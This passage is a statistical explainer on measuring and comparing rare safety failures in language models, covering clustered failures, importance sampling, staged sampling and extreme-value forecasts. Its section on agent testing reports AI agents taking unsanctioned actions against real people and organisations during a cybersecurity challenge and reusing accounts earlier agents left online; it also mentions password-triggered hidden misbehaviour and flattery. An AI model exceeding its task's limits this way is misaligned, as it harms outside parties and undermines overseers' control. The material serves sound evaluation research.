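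One model can therefore determine how much the correction moves every score. Suppose 13 models have no failures, five have one, one has two and one has three. Subtracting the noise gives a reliability of 0.27, and the model with three failures gets a corrected score of 0.29%. If the evaluator leaves that model out, the variance estimate for the other 19 is slightly negative, so the reliability is set to zero. Whether the three failures look like a real difference thus depends on whether the evaluator includes that model when estimating the variance. A full Bayesian analysis would account for the uncertainty in the variance, but with so little data the result would depend mostly on the prior for the variance.

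### Failures that come in clusters

The Poisson distribution and the rule of three both assume that failures are independent. But a model's rare failures often come from a particular weakness, such as failing to recognize a harmful request when it is disguised in a certain way. If the test includes several versions of that request, the failures occur together.

Suppose every such weakness produces three failures. An average model would still have 0.4 failures on average, but they would come from an average of 0.13 weaknesses. A table of 20 average models would include at least one model with 3 failures 93% of the time, instead of 15%. Under the mixture prior, a model with 3 failures would have only a 14% chance of being bad, instead of 59%, because the failures would count as one event. An evaluator who finds 3 failures should therefore check whether they came from the same kind of prompt.

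Clustering also matters when a model has no failures. If the 400 prompts are 40 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always handles all ten wordings the same way, a perfect score reflects only 40 independent requests. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.75% to 7.2%.

Repeating each prompt many times can make this problem much worse. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, proposes this kind of testing and treats each response as an independent trial. One part of the design uses about 225 prompts with 100 responses each at temperature 0. Suppose a model gave no unsafe responses in these roughly 22,500 attempts. The rule of three would put the upper bound on its unsafe response rate at 0.013% if the attempts were independent, but at 1.3% if the model always responded to a given prompt in the same way.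 Assuming independence is reasonable for estimating how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, which is Broadwater's main purpose. The assumption doesn't hold for predictions about new prompts, because failure rates in Broadwater's results varied substantially from prompt to prompt.

### Unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs

Tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) have even fewer independent trials, because one run can take hours and include hundreds of actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the internet, spread across 10 runs. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

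Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. To compare the models, an evaluator needs to know how many runs each one had. Mythos 5 had 43, GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, and the other five models had 44 in total. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such an action | Share of runs, with Wilson interval |
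|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

The 19 actions shouldn't be counted as independent events, because once an agent starts pursuing its task in an unsanctioned way, one action leads to the next. AISI says the actions formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Treating them as independent would give a p-value of about 0.002 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing runs instead, 9 of 43 with 1 of 35, gives a p-value of about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The difference is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks from the figure of 17 of 19.

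The runs weren't fully independent. Some later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so one run could make unsanctioned actions in another more likely. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible without going beyond its limits. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs than the other models, part of the difference would come from the instructions. A p-value of 0.02 is therefore probably too low.

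The five models that took no unsanctioned actions averaged only about nine runs each. With no such action in nine runs, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate is 28%, higher than Mythos 5's measured rate of 21%, so the results can't show that any one of these five models is safer than Mythos 5. The institute switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents open internet access, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

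### Failures of unequal severity

An unsafe rate counts every failure equally. This causes few problems when failures are common and similar, but rare failures can range from giving a slightly careless answer to helping someone commit mass murder.

If one failure in 20 is severe and does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, severe failures account for 84% of the total harm. At an average unsafe rate of 0.1%, they occur once in 20,000 responses, so 98% of tests with 400 prompts won't contain any. Almost all the failures in the measured rate would be ordinary ones. Showing that severe failures are rarer than one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 prompts without one.

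An evaluator can give each response a severity score instead of a simple label and study how often the score exceeds a threshold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expected number of responses above a threshold is the number of prompts multiplied by the probability of exceeding it. A higher threshold leaves fewer responses from which to estimate that probability, so ordinary testing provides the least information about the most severe behaviour.

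The judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If 0.1% of a model's responses are unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, about 10 of every 11 flags will be false. When each model has only a few flags, people can read them all, which removes the false alarms and shows how severe the real failures are. Failures the judge missed are much harder to find, because someone would have to read the hundreds of responses the judge passed.

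### Misses that cost more than false alarms

A test at the 5% level limits false alarms without considering what a miss would cost. For rare, severe failures, wrongly clearing a bad model may cost far more than an unnecessary investigation. If $\pi$ is the probability that a model is bad, and a miss costs $C$ times as much as a false alarm, flagging it has the lower expected cost when

$$\pi C>1-\pi$$

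Under the mixture prior, this gives a different rule for each range of $C$:

| Flag a model with at least | Average models flagged | Bad models missed | Best when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 0.8% | 24% | 0.7 to 7 times a false alarm |
| 2 failures | 6% | 9% | 7 to 70 times a false alarm |
| 1 failure | 33% | 2% | 70 to 700 times a false alarm |

If missing a bad model is more than about 700 times as harmful as a false alarm, even a perfect score on 400 prompts isn't enough to clear a model, so every model needs more testing. These figures assume that 5% of models are bad. Even without that assumption, a single failure can justify investigating a model that is probably average.

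An evaluator can use a lenient threshold, such as a single failure, to decide which models to test further, and a stricter one to decide which to name publicly.

### Test prompts that don't resemble use

Real users send a different mix of prompts than a benchmark contains, and this difference can have a much larger effect when failures are rare.

Suppose a model fails on 0.05% of direct harmful requests and 5% of disguised ones. If 1% of a benchmark's prompts are disguised, its true failure rate on the benchmark is about 0.1%. If 10% of the harmful requests in real use are disguised, its failure rate there is about 0.55%, more than five times higher. The same change has a proportionally smaller effect on a model that often fails on direct requests. If a model fails on 9.6% of direct requests and 50% of disguised ones, its rate rises from 10% to about 14%.

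A test with 400 prompts would contain only four disguised ones, and the model would handle all four safely 81% of the time. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make the estimate of 0.1% more precise without bringing it closer to 0.55%. An evaluator would need to estimate the failure rate for each type of prompt separately, then weight the rates by how common each type is in use.

It can also be hard to say what the right mixture is. Eshra and colleagues used automatically generated prompts to estimate how often 12 language models produced extremely long responses and, for most of them, how often the responses became extremely repetitive. Their method estimates small probabilities without waiting for the behaviour to occur by chance. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, even for the same model, so they present the results as controlled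 comparisons rather than estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

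## Estimating and comparing rare failure rates

Counting rare failures directly soon takes an impractical number of responses. Several methods estimate small failure rates from fewer responses, but they don't all estimate the same quantity. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a model gives an unsafe response to prompt $x$. Some methods estimate $q(x)$ for one fixed prompt over repeated responses, while others estimate its average over a population of prompts, which is the model's true rate.

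A model's failure rate on one prompt can differ from its failure rate across many prompts. Suppose one model fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have a true overall failure rate of 0.1%. If an evaluator collects 100,000 responses to a single prompt, the first model will fail about 100 times and the second will almost certainly never fail. If the evaluator instead collects one response to each of 100,000 different prompts, both will fail about 100 times.

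### The cost of repeated sampling

The simplest way to estimate $q(x)$ is to send the same prompt many times and count the failures. With $K$ responses, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{Kq(x)}$, or one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Getting it down to 20% therefore takes about 25 failures. If the model fails on 0.01% of its responses to a prompt, 25 failures would take about 250,000 responses to that prompt.

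*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,000 responses from each of five open models to each of 313 openly harmful requests. The paper compared these with the single response each model gives to each request when it always picks its most likely next word.

| Model | Prompts with an unsafe response, 1 response | Prompts with at least one unsafe response, 10,000 responses |
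|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are shares of prompts, not unsafe rates, and they can only grow as the evaluator collects more responses. More responses can also change the models' ranking. With few responses per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer prompts than Qwen 2.5 7B, but beyond about 1,000 responses it failed on more. Llama probably has more prompts with a tiny chance of failure, so which model looks safer depends on how often people repeat a request.

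The judge's mistakes also accumulate. An AI judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The judge can't have been that inaccurate on every model, because it flagged nothing for 82% of Olmo's prompts. But if its false-alarm rate varies between models, that could explain part of the differences in the last column.

### Importance sampling

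Importance sampling estimates $q(x)$ from a second model that fails more often. The evaluator collects responses from the second model and gives each unsafe one a weight, which corrects for how much more or less likely it was to appear than in the original model. If the original model gives response $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and the second model gives it with probability $g(y)$, the estimate from $K$ responses is

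$$\hat q(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{f(y_i)}{g(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h(y)$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The evaluator can calculate $f(y)$ and $g(y)$ because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every unsafe response that the original can.

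Suppose the original model fails on 0.1% of its responses to a prompt and the second model on 40%, and that every unsafe response is 400 times as likely from the second model. Each failure then has a weight of 1/400. Among 500 responses from the second model, the evaluator should find about 200 failures, which gives an estimate of $200/400/500=0.1\%$. The standard error is about 0.005 percentage points. To match that by sampling the original model directly, the evaluator would need about 333,000 responses.

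In practice the weights are unequal, and a few large ones can ruin the estimate. Suppose the 0.1% consists of two kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Original model | Second model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 |
| B | 0.02% | 0.01% | 2 |

In 95% of tests with 500 responses, kind B will not appear. The estimate will then be about 0.08%, with a 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.09%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. In most of the other tests, kind B will appear once and raise the estimate to about 0.48%. The estimates still average 0.1% over many tests, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

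A common check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 200 failures of kind A and one of kind B, it is only about 1.4, a clear warning that a single failure dominates the estimate. But if the sample contains no failures of kind B, the effective sample size is 200 and there is no warning, because the check uses only the weights of failures in the sample.

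### Checks against brute force

Angell and colleagues used a modified version of each model as the second model. A version that fails more often can still give worse estimates if its responses differ so much from the original's that the weights become very unequal. They tried several versions on 10% of the prompts and chose the one that should give the least variable estimates. They also made the second model more like the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the original finish responses the modified version had started.

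Angell and colleagues then compared estimates from up to 1,000 responses per prompt with the failure rates in the 10,000 ordinary responses. Importance sampling matched these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of about 0.01%. They also tested two models on prompts that might lead them to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling's advantage over repeated sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

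These checks provide little evidence about the rarest failures. The comparison leaves out prompts with no failures in 10,000 ordinary responses, which are about 257 of the 313 for Olmo. Even when a prompt has 10 failures, the 95% interval for its failure probability runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true probability is 0.001%, at least one failure will appear about 10% of the time, and the brute-force estimate will then be at least ten times too high. Some of the estimates are far too small to check by brute force, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 on one request.

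A precise estimate for one wording is also a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. On the request where Phi-4 had that tiny estimate, its highest estimate for any rewrite was 0.15%. Qwen's estimate on the same request was zero for the original wording but 14% for its worst rewrite. An evaluator using only the original wording would have ranked Qwen as the safest of the three models tested on that request, but comparing each model's worst rewrite made Qwen look by far the least safe.

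The highest of 25 estimates, like the top score in a table, is probably exaggerated, but ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters. In a check on 100 requests with 100 responses each, replacing the original request with its worst rewrite raised the share of requests with at least one unsafe response from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

### Rare failures over a population of prompts

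To estimate how often a model fails across many prompts, an evaluator can apply importance sampling to the prompts instead of the responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on three very small models, for which the true failure rates could be found by brute force. A model "failed" when its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) was one chosen in advance. The inputs were eight types of random token sequences, such as English words or computer code.

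Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested four estimation methods, with roughly 65,000 runs of the model for each. Two used importance sampling. One of these changed the probability of each input token separately, and the other also allowed for combinations of tokens. The remaining two extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, so they did not need to find an input that produces the target.

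They scored each estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, while one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure suits safety work, where underestimates are usually worse. The table shows the average scores, including one for always guessing the same best-fitting number.

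| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, with combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same guess every time | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat extrapolation on average, but even the best scores are far from zero. The scores also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates using known probabilities of other target tokens. An evaluator of real rare failures has no such probabilities.

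The better extrapolation method splits the internal values for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent but only ensures that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimate when the values don't follow a bell curve. Wu and Hilton found that adding inputs improved the method only up to a point, which is consistent with such a bias.

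Eshra and colleagues use another method, which works in stages and needs only the model's responses. The evaluator gives the model 1,000 generated prompts and finds the minimum severity among the most severe tenth of the responses. The next stage randomly varies the prompts that produced that tenth, keeping only variations whose responses reach that minimum, until there are again 1,000 prompts. The stages continue until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity. The estimated probability of reaching the target is the share that does so in the final stage, multiplied by 0.1 once for each earlier stage.

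For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated in three stages how often Qwen3-14B writes at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the responses reached 330 tokens in the first stage, a tenth reached 562 in the second, and 39% reached 20,000 in the third, so the estimate is $0.1\times0.1\times0.39=0.39\%$. This took 2,800 responses. The same number of ordinary samples would include about 11 responses of at least 20,000 tokens, for a relative standard error of 30%. If the responses within each stage were independent, the staged method's error would be about 14%, which ordinary sampling would need about 13,000 responses to match. The real gain is smaller because many prompts in the later stages are variations of one another.

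The method saves more responses when the behaviour is rarer. Estimating a rate of 0.02% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling would be expected to find less than one case in that many. Of the 40 tests of open models, 16 needed only 200 responses, but those tests used ordinary sampling on behaviour that occurred at least 10% of the time.

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases, running their method five times in each. The average of the five runs was within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling in all four cases. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these checks.

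### Forecasting the worst prompts in use

A developer may want to know about prompts even worse than any in the test, because a model in public use receives far more prompts than an evaluator can try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the highest failure probabilities in the test. They convert each probability $q$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$, and assume that the highest score among $n$ prompts grows in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$. This is equivalent to

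$$-\ln q_{\max}(n)=c\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ come from a line fitted to the ten highest scores.

For a simplified example, suppose the line passes through two points. The worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The values of $-\ln q$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln q$ by two thirds. The forecast failure probability is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a failure probability of three in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst in 100,000 would be 6%.

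The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. They support this assumption by analogy with how language models improve with training, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. The highest scores in a small test may also not be far enough into the tail.

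They tested the forecasts on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most tests, they forecast the probability of one specific answer, or of a key word in it, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. The table shows the average error as a factor, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

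| Forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among the new prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a given failure probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten; the other 28% missed by more. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were more accurate than those from 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. For forecasts of the share of prompts above a given probability, averaging across many test sets reduced the typical error from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4, which suggests that much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in each test set.

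A smaller experiment used repeated sampling to estimate how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing such a response.

### Can these estimates separate two models?

In the version of the running example where models fail 0.1% of the time, the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 20% of the average. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is too imprecise to rank those models, but it could still reveal a model that fails 100 times as often as the others.

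Jones and colleagues give no intervals for their forecasts, but their measured errors allow a rough calculation. If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of 6, the two forecasts would have to differ by a factor of about 600 to be significantly different at the 5% level. Using the same prompts for both models might cancel some of the error, but they didn't test this.

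In the closest test, Jones and colleagues forecast which of two prompt-writing AI models would find the prompt with the higher failure probability for a given amount of computing. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

Importance sampling for fixed prompts makes estimates more precise, but only by reducing the noise from sampling responses. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on three of 313 prompts and never on the rest, for an average failure rate of about 0.1%. Even if the evaluator knew all 313 probabilities exactly, the estimate of the model's true rate would have a relative standard error of about 58%, because another set of prompts could easily contain one such prompt or six. If two models like this were tested on separate prompts,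 their failure rates would have to differ roughly fivefold for the evaluator to tell them apart.

The population of prompts may also favour one of the models. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from the vocabulary of a small helper model. They tested two recent models with the same two helpers:

| Behaviour | Helper model | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 7.2% |
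| At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67% | 8.6% |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.61% | 0.09% |

The models rank in the same order with both helpers, but the size of the gap between them differs. Qwen's rate of overlong responses is 55 times Nemotron's with one helper and 13 times with the other. Their repetition rates are almost equal with one helper, while Nemotron's is seven times higher with the other. The gap between models also depends on prompt length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote overlong responses about 14 times as often as Qwen3-14B with 20-token prompts, and about 300 times as often with 80-token prompts.

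Using the same prompts for every model doesn't remove this problem, because the prompts may be more natural for one model than for another. In the same study, GPT-5.4 had an estimated rate of 1.3% for overlong responses, 39 times Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.03%. But Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts before they could produce a long response. Counting only the prompts that passed the filter would reduce the ratio to about 11. The ratio of 39 is more useful to a customer who will use the models with their filters, and the ratio of 11 to someone studying the models themselves.

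An estimator can also work better on one model than on another. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling that treated tokens separately had the best average score on the smallest model but lost much of its advantage on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. This can bias comparisons, because importance sampling usually underestimates the failure rate when it misses a kind of failure. If two models fail equally often, but the estimator finds nearly all of one model's failures and only a fifth of the other's, the second model will look about five times safer.

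Some failures are almost impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to calculate. A search would also fail to find misbehavior that occurs only when a prompt contains a secret password, so a model with this flaw could get a lower estimated failure rate than a model with more obvious weaknesses.

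Before comparing two models, the evaluator should therefore test the estimator on both, using a milder failure that is common enough to count directly. If that failure occurs in 0.1% of responses, about 25,000 ordinary responses per model would measure its rate with a relative error of 20%. If the estimator is accurate for one model and five times too low for the other, a fivefold gap in the estimates for the rarer failure could come entirely from the estimator's error. Failing this check is a good reason not to compare the models, though passing it doesn't prove that the estimator also works for rarer failures.

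### Reporting upper bounds, severity and near misses

If the estimates can't support a ranking, the evaluator can still publish each model's results. An entry might read "no failures in 400 prompts (95% upper bound 0.75%), four partly unsafe responses, none severe". The upper bound comes from the rule of three and applies only to the kind of prompts in the test.

An importance-sampling estimate of zero may be too low, because the second model may never produce the original model's failures. Drawing a fixed share of the responses, say half, from the original model helps guard against this. If none of 1,000 responses is unsafe, the 500 from the original model give an upper bound of 0.6% for that prompt. The other 500 can't lower this bound without further assumptions about which failures the second model can produce. Importance sampling can make an estimate much more precise, but a guaranteed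 upper bound still requires as many responses from the original model as it would without importance sampling.

Evaluators get more data from near misses than from failures. Near misses include partly unsafe responses and prompts on which the model has a small but measurable chance of failing. Eshra and colleagues' first stage also provides a simple severity measure, the length that a tenth of a model's responses reach. It was 878 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3,706 for GPT-5.4. About 100 of each model's responses exceeded its figure, so neither figure depends on just a handful of extreme responses.

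A model with more near misses doesn't always have more failures. With the same helper model, a tenth of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's responses reached 2,035 tokens, while a tenth of GPT-OSS-20B's reached 1,425. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was about 14 times as likely to reach 20,000 tokens. Evaluators can use near misses to decide which models and prompts to test further, but should report them separately from failures and not use them to rank models on rare failures.
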